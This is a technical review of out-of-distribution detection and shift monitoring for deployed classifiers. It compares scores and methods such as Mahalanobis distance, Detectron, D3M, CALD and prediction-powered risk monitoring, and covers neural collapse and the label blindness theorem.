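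The OOD collections are sorted into near, mid and far groups by distance in the features of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. For CIFAR-10, the near group is CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the mid group includes house numbers, and the far group is textures and photographs of places. The groups depend on the training set, so house numbers are in the far group when the training set is TinyImageNet.

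Their measures, AURC and AUGRC, track the errors among accepted inputs as a system accepts more of them, starting with those it is most confident about. If it accepts 50 of 100 inputs and gets 5 of those wrong, the error rate is 5 out of 50, or 10%, for AURC and 5 out of 100, or 5%, for AUGRC. Both measures average these rates over all possible cut-offs, and lower is better. When testing OOD detection, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier left out the familiar images that the network misclassified, which removes the effect that gave the maximum logit its lead on ImageNet-OOD.

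They ranked the scores within each experiment, averaged the ranks, and reported the group statistically indistinguishable from the best. The table shows the scores they single out in these groups.

| Task | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors on familiar images | MSP, generalised entropy | MSP, generalised entropy |
| Finding near new classes | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA error |
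| Finding mid and far new classes | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA error |

Generalised entropy is a variant of predictive entropy. The less familiar scores work as follows:

- NNGuide multiplies the energy score by a measure of how similar the input's features are to those of confident training examples nearby.
- fDBD is Liu and Qin's score based on distances to the class boundaries.
- CTM is the cosine of the angle between the input's features and the closest class's weight vector.
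- GradNorm multiplies the size of the features by how far the class probabilities are from being equal.
- Kernel PCA error measures how poorly the main patterns of variation in the training features reproduce the input's features.

NNGuide contains the energy score, and fDBD and CTM use the classifier's weights, so none of the three is a plain feature distance. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, who describe these methods as "geometry-aware", also included Mahalanobis distance in their study but don't name it among the best methods. Their findings therefore don't contradict the poor results for plain distances on ImageNet-OOD.

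All of the OOD collections contain new classes, so the study doesn't test changed appearance alone. The far collections also differ from the familiar images in style, which may partly explain why geometry helps more on them.

### Neural collapse

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier explain the different winners by neural collapse, a pattern that classifiers approach late in training. It has four parts:

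1. The features of each class shrink towards the class mean.
2. Measured from the overall mean, the class means become equally long and spread out at equal angles, as far apart as possible.
3. Each class's weight vector in the last layer points in the same direction as its mean.
4. The classifier therefore chooses the class with the nearest mean.

This is different from feature collapse, where unfamiliar inputs receive the same features as familiar ones.

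Neural collapse should help CTM. With three classes in two dimensions, the class directions are 120 degrees apart. A familiar image's features lie almost exactly along one of them, so its highest cosine is close to 1. An unfamiliar image whose features fall midway between two directions is 60 degrees from each, so its highest cosine is 0.5.

On TinyImageNet, VGG-13 came close to this pattern. Converted to a cosine, the study's measure of alignment between weight vectors and class means was about 0.98 for VGG-13 but only 0.44 for the transformer. The transformer's weight vectors poorly indicate where familiar features lie, which would explain why CTM did less well on it. GradNorm and kernel PCA error don't need this alignment, and both improved when the researchers first reduced the features to the main directions of variation within the predicted class.

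The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of neural collapse. The two networks also differ in architecture and in what they learned before fine-tuning, and some of the supposedly new classes may have appeared in the transformer's earlier training. The explanation also depends on unfamiliar images falling into the gaps between classes. In Li and colleagues' network for classifying airplanes, cats and trucks, the features of dog images fell among those of cat images, and tighter classes wouldn't have separated them.

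### Rulers and annotations in medical images

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, studied changes in appearance that don't alter the diagnosis. They trained networks on 90% of 1,403 skin images without rulers and used 250 images with rulers as the OOD inputs. They did the same with breast ultrasound, using 552 images without written annotations and 228 with them. They trained each of two convolutional networks five times.

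The table gives the average AUROC for separating images with the ruler or annotation from those without it, and for separating wrong diagnoses from correct ones.

| Images and network | Artefact, MSP | Artefact, Mahalanobis | Wrong diagnosis, MSP | Wrong diagnosis, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet18 | 49.3 | 76.9 | 64.0 | 62.1 |
| Skin, VGG16 | 51.9 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 57.8 |
| Ultrasound, ResNet18 | 55.8 | 77.1 | 66.3 | 52.7 |
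| Ultrasound, VGG16 | 52.4 | 72.5 | 62.4 | 52.2 |

Mahalanobis distance detected the artefacts far better than MSP, which was hardly better than guessing. MSP was better at finding wrong diagnoses in all four cases, though by less than two points in one.

To find out how the artefacts affected the diagnoses, Anthony and Kamnitsas made a counterfactual copy of each of the 478 OOD images. They marked the pixels covered by the ruler or annotation, replaced them with pixels from elsewhere in the same image, and smoothed the edges. They avoided generative models, which might have introduced a new artefact or changed the correct diagnosis. They then ran the network on both versions. If the diagnosis was correct on the original but wrong on the copy, they attributed the correct diagnosis to the artefact. This is an approximation, because the retouching itself may have changed some diagnoses.

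The comparison showed that an artefact can raise the network's confidence in both wrong and correct diagnoses. One likely reason is that part of a ruler may resemble a pattern that the network associates with a class. MSP can't detect a ruler that makes the network more confident.

This also complicates the failure-detection results. When Anthony and Kamnitsas discarded predictions with low MSP, the remaining diagnoses were more accurate, but the proportion of images with artefacts hardly fell. Among the remaining artefact images, a larger share were diagnosed correctly only because of the artefact. The AUROC for failure detection counts these diagnoses as successes, although the network might fail at another clinic where rulers appeared with different diagnoses. Discarding images by Mahalanobis distance removed more of the artefacts, but the remaining diagnoses could be less accurate than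 with no filter.

The Mahalanobis scores in this study come from an early layer, where rulers and writing are easiest to detect, rather than from the last hidden layer. The choice of layer can matter for other changes too. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) applied their own similarity score to each layer of a vision transformer separately. Textures and corrupted photographs stood out more in earlier layers, while renditions and the new classes in NINCO stood out most in the last.

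### How the network and the test images change the ranking

The studies agree well when the goal is failure detection. Probability-based scores were best on ImageNet-OOD and for both of Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's networks, and they beat Mahalanobis distance in all four medical comparisons. Feature distance responds more strongly than probability-based scores to changed appearance, both on ImageNet-OOD and in the medical images. Whether that is an advantage depends on what the user wants flagged.

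The studies disagree about new classes, partly because they use different networks. Karmacharya and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet-1K, on the same eight collections of new classes. Four contain fairly ordinary photographs of objects, plants and animals. The other four look very different from most of ImageNet: textures, handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and medical images of COVID-19 patients. Averaging their AUROC results within each group gives:

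| Score | ResNet-50, ordinary photographs | ResNet-50, other images | Transformer, ordinary photographs | Transformer, other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 82.9 | 91.4 | 70.2 | 71.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.9 | 88.1 | 86.5 | 92.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0 | 98.4 | 81.9 | 93.0 |

On ordinary photographs, energy leads Mahalanobis distance by 23 points with the ResNet-50 but trails it by 16 with the transformer. Feature distance also beat MSP in Janiak and colleagues' tests on twelve transformers. We therefore shouldn't extend the poor results for feature distance on ImageNet-OOD from convolutional networks to transformers.

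With ResNet-50, energy and nearest-neighbour distance score almost the same over all eight collections, at 87.1 and 87.2. But energy is 7 points better on ordinary photographs and 7 points worse on images that look very different. A benchmark with more digits and textures would therefore favour distance, and one with more photographs of objects would favour energy.

Choosing the best network for each score can also hide differences. Han, He and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, tested 22 detectors on underwater images from a bay in southern China. The near OOD images showed other kinds of plankton, and the far ones included bubbles and particles. ViM did best, especially on the far images, but the paper reports each detector's result on whichever of nine networks suited it best. A monitoring station that has already chosen its network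 can't assume that ViM would do best on it.

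## When does a shift reduce accuracy, and can that be detected without labels?

A detector can flag inputs from a new scanner or in a new writing style without showing whether the classifier makes more mistakes on them. Accuracy depends on where those inputs fall relative to the classifier's decision boundary.

### The mistake region

Suppose a fixed rule gives every possible input its correct label. The classifier's answer differs from the rule's on some set of inputs, which we can call the mistake region, M. Let P be the distribution of inputs before a shift and Q the distribution after it. P(M) and Q(M) are then the probabilities that an input lands in M, which makes them the error rates before and after. Accuracy is one minus the error rate, so

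fall in accuracy = [1 − P(M)] − [1 − Q(M)] = Q(M) − P(M)

When only the distribution of inputs shifts, the classifier and the labeling rule stay the same, so the mistake region (the set of inputs the classifier gets wrong) does too. Accuracy falls by exactly the amount of probability the shift adds to that region. Inputs can move any distance without affecting accuracy, as long as they don't cross the region's border. This reasoning doesn't apply to concept shift, which changes the labeling rule and therefore the mistake region.

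Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, write the same quantity in terms of r, an input's density after the shift divided by its density before. The fall in accuracy is the average of r − 1 over the original inputs, with correct predictions counted as zero. If the model gets 10% of the original inputs wrong and each of these becomes 1.8 times as common, accuracy falls by 0.8 × 10%, or 8 percentage points. Unlike Q(M) − P(M), this version applies only if every new input was already possible before the shift.

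Total variation is a common measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between them in the probability of any single set of inputs, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. M is one such set, so accuracy can't change by more than the total variation. It can change by much less, though, and in either direction. Here are three possible shifts for a classifier that starts with an error rate of 10%:

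| Shift | Total variation | New error rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs move to a new region where the classifier is also wrong 10% of the time | 1 | 10% | none |
| 8% of inputs move into the mistake region | 0.08 | 18% | −8 points |
| 8% of inputs move out of the mistake region | 0.08 | 2% | +8 points |

When all inputs move to a new region where the model is equally accurate, an ideal detector could tell every new input from every old one. When 8% of inputs move into the mistake region, accuracy falls, but individual inputs are much harder to tell apart. No threshold on any score can flag a share of new inputs more than 8 percentage points above the share of old inputs, which limits the AUROC to about 0.58. A test on a large enough batch would detect the 8% change, but it would also detect an equally large move out of the mistake region, which improves accuracy.

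Telling whether a shift reduces or improves accuracy therefore requires some knowledge of where the classifier makes mistakes. Nobody knows exactly where they are. In a two-class problem, anyone who did could remove every error by reversing the classifier's answers in M. Confidence provides an estimate of how likely each answer is to be wrong. If MSP equalled the probability of a correct answer for every input, the average MSP of a batch would equal its expected accuracy. But training does not ensure that MSP equals this probability for inputs unlike the training data.

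### Distance and lost accuracy

Distance from the training data can still be a useful warning if more distant inputs happen to be harder to classify. In a 2026 study of classifiers that detect security flaws in software, accuracy fell from 0.680 to 0.539 as distance grew. If the labelling rule stayed the same, the probability of an input landing in the mistake region rose from 32.0% to 46.1%. Confidence barely changed, so a monitor that tracked it would have missed most of this loss. But the farthest shift didn't reduce accuracy the most, so distance didn't reliably rank the shifts by accuracy loss.

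The TabMF result, on tabular data, looks stronger. Embedding distance had a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy loss, but over only nine tasks. Even if those tasks were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.70 to 0.99. A high correlation also doesn't give a threshold for the next task, since the same distance may mean a two-point drop in accuracy on one table and a ten-point drop on another. A shift can also be easy to detect without reducing accuracy. On text, perplexity separated business reviews from short film reviews almost perfectly, but the classifier's accuracy rose slightly.

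### Detectron: training classifiers to disagree

Disagreement tests use the fact that many different classifiers can fit the same training data about equally well, rather than measuring distance directly. If the training data determine the answer for a new input, a classifier that answers differently there will also do worse on the training data. Otherwise, another classifier can give a different answer and still fit the training data almost as well.

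Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a test called Detectron:

1. Start with the deployed classifier f, its labelled training data and a batch of new inputs without labels.
2. Train another classifier of the same type. Reward it for correct answers on the training data and, with a much smaller weight, for disagreeing with f on the new batch.
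3. Remove the inputs on which it disagrees with f, and train another classifier to disagree on the rest. Stop after five classifiers, or when no inputs remain.
4. Calculate the share of the batch on which at least one of these classifiers disagreed with f.
5. Repeat the procedure on 100 ID batches of the same size, which can happen before deployment. Raise an alarm if the new batch's disagreement rate is above the 95th percentile of the ID rates.

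With two classes, training a classifier to disagree only requires flipping the labels. With N classes, Detectron minimises the disagreement cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p over the N − 1 classes that f didn't predict. If f classifies a photograph as a dog, a new classifier that gives dog, cat and horse probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 has a disagreement loss of 3.00. Probabilities of 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49 reduce it to 0.71. For a batch of n inputs, this loss has a weight of 1/(n + 1), which is meant to make disagreement on the whole batch worth less than one more correct answer on the training data.

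Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on three shifts that lower accuracy. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of images in the CIFAR-10 classes, Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from different hospitals, and the heart disease data come from patients in different health systems. The table shows the percentage of shifted batches that each method detected at a 5% false-alarm rate. The entropy version of Detectron averages the class probabilities of f and the new classifiers, then compares the entropy of these averages between new and ID inputs.

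| Method | CIFAR-10.1, 10 inputs | CIFAR-10.1, 50 inputs | Camelyon17, 10 inputs | Camelyon17, 50 inputs | Heart disease, 10 inputs | Heart disease, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 5 | 4 | 16 | 89 | 11 | 66 |
| Entropy of an ordinary ensemble | 33 | 68 | 14 | 82 | 13 | 64 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37 | 83 | 97 | 96 | 24 | 82 |
| Detectron, entropy | 35 | 92 | 97 | 100 | 45 | 100 |

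Detectron's largest gain is on Camelyon17, where it can detect the shift from ten images but the other two methods cannot. On CIFAR-10.1, relative Mahalanobis distance detects the shift no more often than it raises false alarms, even though the classifier's accuracy has dropped.

All three shifts are harmful, so these results show that Detectron is sensitive, but not that it distinguishes harmful shifts from benign ones. A method that responded to every change in the inputs would do just as well. The accompanying theorem likewise proves that enough extra disagreement implies a covariate shift, but not that it implies a loss of accuracy, because the deployed classifier may be right on the inputs where the other classifiers disagree with it.

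Detectron also needs the original training data and some new training for every batch it tests. Classifiers that train for too long learn to disagree on ID inputs too. In one experiment, the gap between disagreement on new inputs and on ID inputs was widest after about 50 training batches and then shrank. Ginsberg and colleagues also warn that Detectron can miss harmful shifts if the classifier type is too simple, because there may be no suitable alternative classifier that disagrees.

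### D3M: sampling instead of retraining

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), which avoids retraining. D3M uses a network with a Bayesian last layer, which gives each input a Gaussian distribution over logits rather than a single fixed vector of logits.

1. **Train:** Fit the network to labelled data. Its official answer for an input is the class with the highest average probability over the possible logits.
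2. **Calibrate:** Take a batch of ID inputs, without their labels. For each input, draw a set of logits, convert them to probabilities and draw a class at random from those probabilities. The disagreement rate is the share of inputs whose random class differs from the official answer. Repeat the draw many times and keep the highest rate, then do the same for many ID batches.
3. **Deploy:** Calculate the highest rate for a new batch in the same way, and raise an alarm if it is unusually high compared with the ID batches.

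D3M therefore takes little compute and no longer needs the training data after deployment, but it is also much closer to a confidence score than its description suggests. D3M draws each input's class separately at random, so no single alternative classifier has to disagree consistently. The expected disagreement rate is the average probability of drawing a class other than the official answer. If that answer has a probability of 0.9 for every input, about 10% of the drawn classes will disagree with it. Taking the highest of many rates raises this figure, and a temperature setting adjusts the probabilities, but a confident wrong answer still adds very little to the disagreement rate.

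With batches of 50, D3M detected 74% of shifted batches on CIFAR-10.1, 99% on Camelyon17 and 69% on the heart disease data. Detectron's disagreement version detected 83%, 96% and 82%. The comparison favours D3M because its permitted false-alarm rate was 10%, while the figures for its rivals are identical to those that Ginsberg and colleagues reported at 5%. D3M's results also varied widely between runs. On the heart disease data, its average detection rate was 38% with 10 patients (standard deviation 19 points) and 25% with 20 patients (standard deviation 28 points).

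Unlike the Detectron experiments, the D3M study includes a benign shift. The researchers trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, and ran it on later half-year periods. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. In another experiment, they trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and gradually added patients of other ages. Performance fell clearly and all the methods detected it, so D3M's advantage on these records was that it raised fewer alarms when performance had hardly changed.

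### From disagreement to harm

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues also try to prove that disagreement and harm occur together. Their argument works in one direction, from harm to disagreement. If accuracy falls while the labelling rule stays fixed, the deployed classifier must disagree with that rule more often than before. The rule is itself an accurate classifier, so at least one accurate classifier shows increased disagreement, provided the rule is among the classifiers under consideration.

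An alarm depends on the opposite inference, from disagreement to lost accuracy, but the lemma never justifies that inference because no actual shift can satisfy its condition. The proof requires the rate of disagreement between two classifiers to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation and ε is a limit on the error rate. But the probability of any set of inputs, including the set on which the classifiers disagree, can rise by at most the total variation, and therefore by at most κ.

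A shift can also reduce accuracy without triggering an alarm. An ideal version of D3M finds the highest rate at which any accurate classifier disagrees with f on the old data, and compares it with the highest rate on the new data. These maximums may come from different classifiers. Suppose f's error rate rises from 10% to 18%. If one accurate classifier already disagreed with f on 20% of the old inputs, and none disagrees on more than 18% of the new ones, the maximum has fallen even though accuracy has dropped by 8 points. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues prove that in this situation the detection rate is about as low as the false-alarm rate, however many inputs arrive. The situation is less likely when f is more accurate, because fewer other classifiers can match its performance.

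### CALD: disagreement in a pretrained tabular network

Neither approach suits prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which developers pretrain on millions of artificial tables. A PFN takes a new table's labelled and unlabelled rows as input and predicts the missing labels without further training. Retraining it to produce a rival classifier would take an enormous amount of compute. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues proposed CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement), which changes only the decoder, the small final part that turns features into class scores.

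1. Set aside some labelled ID rows, called the anchor, and record the PFN's predictions for a batch of 128 unlabelled rows.
2. Adjust the decoder for 50 steps. Each step tries to keep the anchor predictions correct while changing the predictions for the batch.
3. Record the anchor loss, which is the decoder's average cross-entropy on the anchor's true labels.
4. Restore the original decoder and repeat the procedure with 50 different ID batches.
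5. Raise an alarm if the new batch's anchor loss is below the 5% quantile of the ID losses.

A low anchor loss is the warning sign because the decoder can change the batch predictions without affecting the anchor predictions only when the two occupy different parts of the feature space. If the batch resembles the anchor, changing its predictions also damages the anchor predictions, so the anchor loss stays high.

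The effect of a single step makes this more precise. Let gₐ be the gradient of the anchor loss and gₑ the gradient of the disagreement loss. With a small step size η,

change in anchor loss ≈ −η(‖gₐ‖² + gₐ · gₑ)

For one anchor row and one batch row, gₐ · gₑ equals the dot product of the two rows' features times a number that depends on the predicted probabilities.

Suppose there are two classes, the features have length 1, and the network assigns both rows to the same class with a probability of 0.8, which is correct for the anchor but wrong for the other row. Then ‖gₐ‖² is 0.08 and the probability term is −0.32. If the features are identical, their dot product is 1, and a step size of 0.1 raises the anchor loss by 0.024. If the features are at right angles, their dot product is 0, and the same step lowers the anchor loss by 0.008. Rows from opposite classes also conflict, because the probability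 term and the dot product both change sign, so their product remains negative.

CALD's signal therefore depends partly on how similar the batch's features are to the anchor's. A batch with unfamiliar features can lower the anchor loss even if every prediction is right. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues found this in a two-dimensional simulation where they moved the inputs parallel to the boundary between two classes, which does not reduce accuracy. CALD stayed near chance when the inputs moved 0.7 standard deviations but raised false alarms at 2.1 and 7.1.

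### CALD and simpler scores on 14 datasets

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues compared CALD with 15 other methods on 14 datasets, using two PFNs, TabPFN and TabICL. Seven datasets are ordinary tables, and the other seven contain images or text that a pretrained network has converted into features. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. This cut-off is based on the random error in 1,280 observations, not on how much loss matters in practice. The 4.4-point fall on the bank marketing data therefore doesn't count as harmful, though some banks would want to know about it.

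The table gives the percentage of batches that raised an alarm, so low numbers are better for the seven benign shifts and high numbers for the seven harmful ones. Each method's threshold allowed 5% false alarms on unshifted data.

| Dataset | Change in accuracy (points) | MSP | Entropy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | +9.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
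| Diabetes Readmission | +2.3 | 36 | 39 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 100 |
| Amazon Reviews | −1.5 | 22 | 20 | 29 | 22 | 8 | 13 |
| Credit Default | −2.8 | 45 | 39 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 24 |
| Folktables Income | −3.1 | 47 | 50 | 88 | 77 | 2 | 58 |
| Bank Marketing | −4.4 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| CelebA | −4.5 | 37 | 61 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 3 |
| **Average, benign** | | **55** | **58** | **87** | **86** | **53** | **43** |
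| CivilComments | −7.4 | 100 | 100 | 32 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Camelyon17 | −8.9 | 97 | 98 | 43 | 95 | 19 | 100 |
| Waterbirds | −11.6 | 100 | 100 | 18 | 97 | 46 | 99 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | −12.4 | 96 | 97 | 55 | 10 | 100 | 99 |
| UCI Heart Disease | −15.6 | 74 | 77 | 100 | 99 | 71 | 71 |
| PACS | −27.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Covertype | −83.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Average, harmful** | | **95** | **96** | **64** | **86** | **77** | **95** |

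Adult Income is the clearest case of a large shift that does not reduce accuracy. The classifier predicts whether a person has a high income, and the shifted data contain a larger share of women, who are less likely to have a high income in this dataset. Predicting low income is therefore correct more often, and accuracy rises by 9.4 points. MSP, entropy, Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance raised an alarm on every batch, while CALD raised none.

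Mahalanobis distance ranks several of these shifts in the wrong order. It flagged every Adult Income batch but only 18% of Waterbirds batches, where accuracy fell by 11.6 points.

CALD's advantage over MSP, the simplest score, is much smaller than the Adult Income result suggests. With TabICL, both detected 95% of harmful shifts, while CALD raised false alarms on 43% of benign ones and MSP on 55%. But Adult Income accounts for this whole difference. Over the other six benign datasets, CALD raised alarms on 50% of batches and MSP on 48%. With TabPFN, CALD missed most of the shifted Camelyon17 and Waterbirds batches. GradOrth, another of the 15 methods, detected almost as many harmful batches as CALD did with TabPFN (76%) but raised alarms on only 36% of benign ones.

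Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues acknowledge that CALD raises false alarms on benign shifts. It raised alarms on nearly every batch of the bank and diabetes data with both networks, TabPFN and TabICL, and often on the credit, Folktables and CelebA data with one of the two. They often quote the better network's result for each dataset, but a user without labels wouldn't know which network to choose. They suggest that TabPFN does worse on some shifts because its decoder is about ten times smaller than TabICL's, which leaves less room to change the batch predictions independently.

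### What the guarantees cover

CALD guarantees a false-alarm rate of 3/51, or 5.9%, when the new batch comes from the same distribution as the 50 ID batches. The new batch's anchor loss is then equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking, and CALD raises an alarm when it is among the three lowest. The guarantee doesn't extend to benign shifts, because they change the distribution.

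The guarantee also doesn't cover the tuning behind the table above, because it requires the researchers to fix all settings in advance. They instead chose the learning rate for each dataset and network using both ID data and known OOD data. They report that a single fixed learning rate gave similar average detection, with false-alarm rates close to the theoretical limit on unshifted data.

A separate theorem on detection shows that OOD batches have a lower expected anchor loss than ID batches if the OOD features are close enough to orthogonal to the anchor's features. The researchers found that this condition failed on all ten datasets they checked, so the theorem applies only to shifts more extreme than those in the experiments. They also measured the conflict between the two gradients directly, and it was weaker on OOD batches in nine of the ten datasets. This supports the proposed mechanism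 but doesn't connect it to lost accuracy.

To make that connection, they suggest a second signal, the average probability that the network gives the true labels on the anchor minus the average MSP on the new batch. The combined detector raises an alarm only if the anchor loss is unusually low and this drop in confidence is large enough, so adding the second signal can only remove alarms. However, the drop in confidence equals the loss of accuracy only if confidence still matches accuracy on average after the shift, and nobody can check that without labels. The added requirement would suppress correct alarms in cases like the vulnerability classifiers, whose confidence barely changed as their accuracy fell.

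### Monitoring with a few labels

A small number of true labels removes the need for these assumptions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a small labelled sample with many unlabelled inputs. Another model, such as a large language model, supplies artificial labels for all of them. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the estimated error rate is

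η × (artificial error rate, unlabelled inputs) + (true error rate, labelled inputs) − η × (artificial error rate, labelled inputs)

The artificial error rate is the share of inputs on which the deployed model disagrees with the artificial labels, and η controls the weight of those labels.

Suppose η is 1, and the artificial error rate is 12% on 1,000 unlabelled inputs. On 50 labelled inputs, the true error rate is 18% and the artificial rate is 10%. The artificial rate is 8 points too low on the labelled inputs, so the corrected estimate is 12 + 8 = 20%. If every artificial error in the labelled sample is also a true error, the standard error is about 4.0 points, compared with 5.4 using the 50 labels alone.

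The estimate is unbiased however bad the artificial labels are, as long as the labelled inputs are a random sample of the same data. Poor labels only make it noisier, and setting η to 0 ignores them. Using the deployed model to supply the artificial labels wouldn't help, because they would always match its predictions. Both artificial error rates would then be zero, and the estimate would depend only on the 50 true labels.

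The monitor calculates an upper limit on the error rate before deployment and a lower limit on the average error rate since. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower limits hold at all times simultaneously, so if the two limits have failure probabilities of 2.5% each, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even with daily checks. An alarm is false if the average error rate hasn't risen by more than the tolerance, so this guarantee covers benign shifts. It also covers concept shift, because the true labels reflect the new rule.

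The drawback is that the alarm needs a safety margin. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard way to calculate the upper limit, adds 4.3 points to the measured error rate when there are 1,000 labelled examples from before deployment. If that rate was 10% and the tolerance is 5 points, the lower limit must exceed 19.3% to trigger an alarm. A rise to 18% would almost never trigger one, no matter how long it lasted. With 10,000 examples, the threshold falls to 16.4%. Zhang, Cai and colleagues use a tighter calculation than Hoeffding's and report faster and more accurate monitoring than earlier methods on image classification, language model and telecommunications tasks.

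Averaging over the whole period since deployment also delays the response to a late change. If the error rate is 10% for 90 days and then jumps to 18%, the average doesn't pass 15% until more than 150 days after the jump, even with perfect measurements.

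## Why do detectors miss changes that alter the correct label?

A monitor that receives true labels can respond to a new labelling rule, but a score computed from the inputs alone can't. In the earlier hypertension example, a new guideline lowers the blood-pressure threshold from 140 to 130. Suppose the same kinds of patient keep coming. We can write the distribution of records x and diagnoses y as

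p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x)

The new guideline changes p(y | x) but not p(x). Any score from a fixed network depends only on the patient's record, x, so the distribution of scores doesn't change either. If we draw one patient from before the change and one from after, each is equally likely to have the higher score. The AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5 for any such score.

Accuracy can fall sharply in the meantime. If the network applied the old rule perfectly and 12% of patients have readings from 130 to 139, its error rate rises from zero to 12%. Larger batches don't help, because the inputs come from the same distribution before and after the change. Detectron, D3M and CALD would raise alarms only at their ordinary false-alarm rates. To detect the change, someone has to supply new labels or read the new guideline.

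Most changes that alter the correct label also change the input. A frown looks different from a smile, and an X-ray with a fracture looks different from one without. But a feature-distance score depends only on the features the network extracts, which may not preserve that difference. If ID and OOD inputs have the same distribution of features, every score computed from those features has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

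### The label blindness theorem

In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, detectors that learn without labels miss changes that alter the correct label. They call this "label blindness". Labels are expensive, so many researchers train the network on a surrogate task that doesn't need them. In SimCLR, for example, software makes two altered copies of each photograph by cropping, flipping and recolouring it. The network learns to give the two copies similar features and different photographs different features. The detector then uses a feature-distance score.

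The theorem uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(z) is the average number of bits needed to record z. The mutual information I(x; z) is the number of bits that z reveals about x, and it is zero if the two are independent. For a task with label y:

- Features z are **sufficient** if I(x; y | z) = 0, so that once we know z, the input tells us nothing more about y.
- Sufficient features are **minimal** if we can compute them from any other sufficient features. They contain nothing that the task doesn't need.
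- The **information-bottleneck loss** is L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y). It goes up with every bit that z keeps about the input and down with every bit that z keeps about the task, and β sets the balance.

Suppose an input has two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and x₁ alone determines the surrogate label y₁. Then, by the theorem, any sufficient features z that minimise the loss contain no information about x₂, so I(x₂; z) = 0.

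For example, suppose the inputs are faces, x₁ is the person's identity, x₂ is their expression, and the surrogate task is to recognise the person. If there are four equally common people, each happy half the time and angry half the time, it takes 2 bits to record the person and 1 more to record the expression. With β = 2, features that record only the person have a loss of 2 − 2 × 2 = −2. Features that record both have a higher loss of 3 − 2 × 2 = −1, so the best features leave out the expression.

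The general proof follows the same reasoning:

1. The features are a fixed function of the input, so I(x; z) equals H(z).
2. All sufficient features have the same mutual information with y₁. They differ in loss only through H(z), so the best ones have the smallest entropy.
3. Sufficient features must determine y₁, so their entropy is at least H(y₁). Features that record y₁ and nothing else reach this minimum.
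4. Because x₂ is independent of x₁, recording anything about it takes extra bits. The best features therefore depend on x₁ alone.

Choosing the training images by expression doesn't help. If identity and expression are independent, removing all the angry faces leaves the same mix of people, so the network learns the same features. The angry faces then have the same distribution of features as the happy ones, so no distance based on those features can separate them.

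Real identities and expressions are unlikely to be perfectly independent. For these approximate cases, Yang, Yu and Desell turn to Fano's inequality, which links a detector's error rate e to the information in the features. When there are only two possible answers, ID and OOD, it reduces to

−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) ≥ H(y) − I(z; y)

where y now records whether the input is OOD. If half of the inputs are OOD, H(y) is 1 bit. Features with no information about y then force an error rate of 50%. With 0.01 bits the error rate is at least 44%, with 0.1 bits at least 32%, and with 0.5 bits at least 11%.

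If a detector catches a change that alters the correct label, its features must contain the information needed to detect it. Missing the change doesn't show that the information is absent, because the detector may be using the features badly.

### Do real networks discard that much?

The theorem covers networks that minimise the information-bottleneck loss, but the ordinary training loss has no term for I(x; z). Yang, Yu and Desell assume that deep networks compress their inputs anyway. They cite a 2017 experiment by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, in which small networks first gained information about the labels and then slowly lost information about the inputs.

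Later evidence on compression is mixed. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2023) call the results inconsistent in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, a review that Yang, Yu and Desell rely on for their definitions. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes tests in which tanh networks compressed their inputs and ReLU networks did not. Yang, Yu and Desell use a ResNet-50, which is a ReLU network. In contrast, *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) found that a language model with 7 billion parameters closely followed the predicted two phases, while smaller models struggled to compress.

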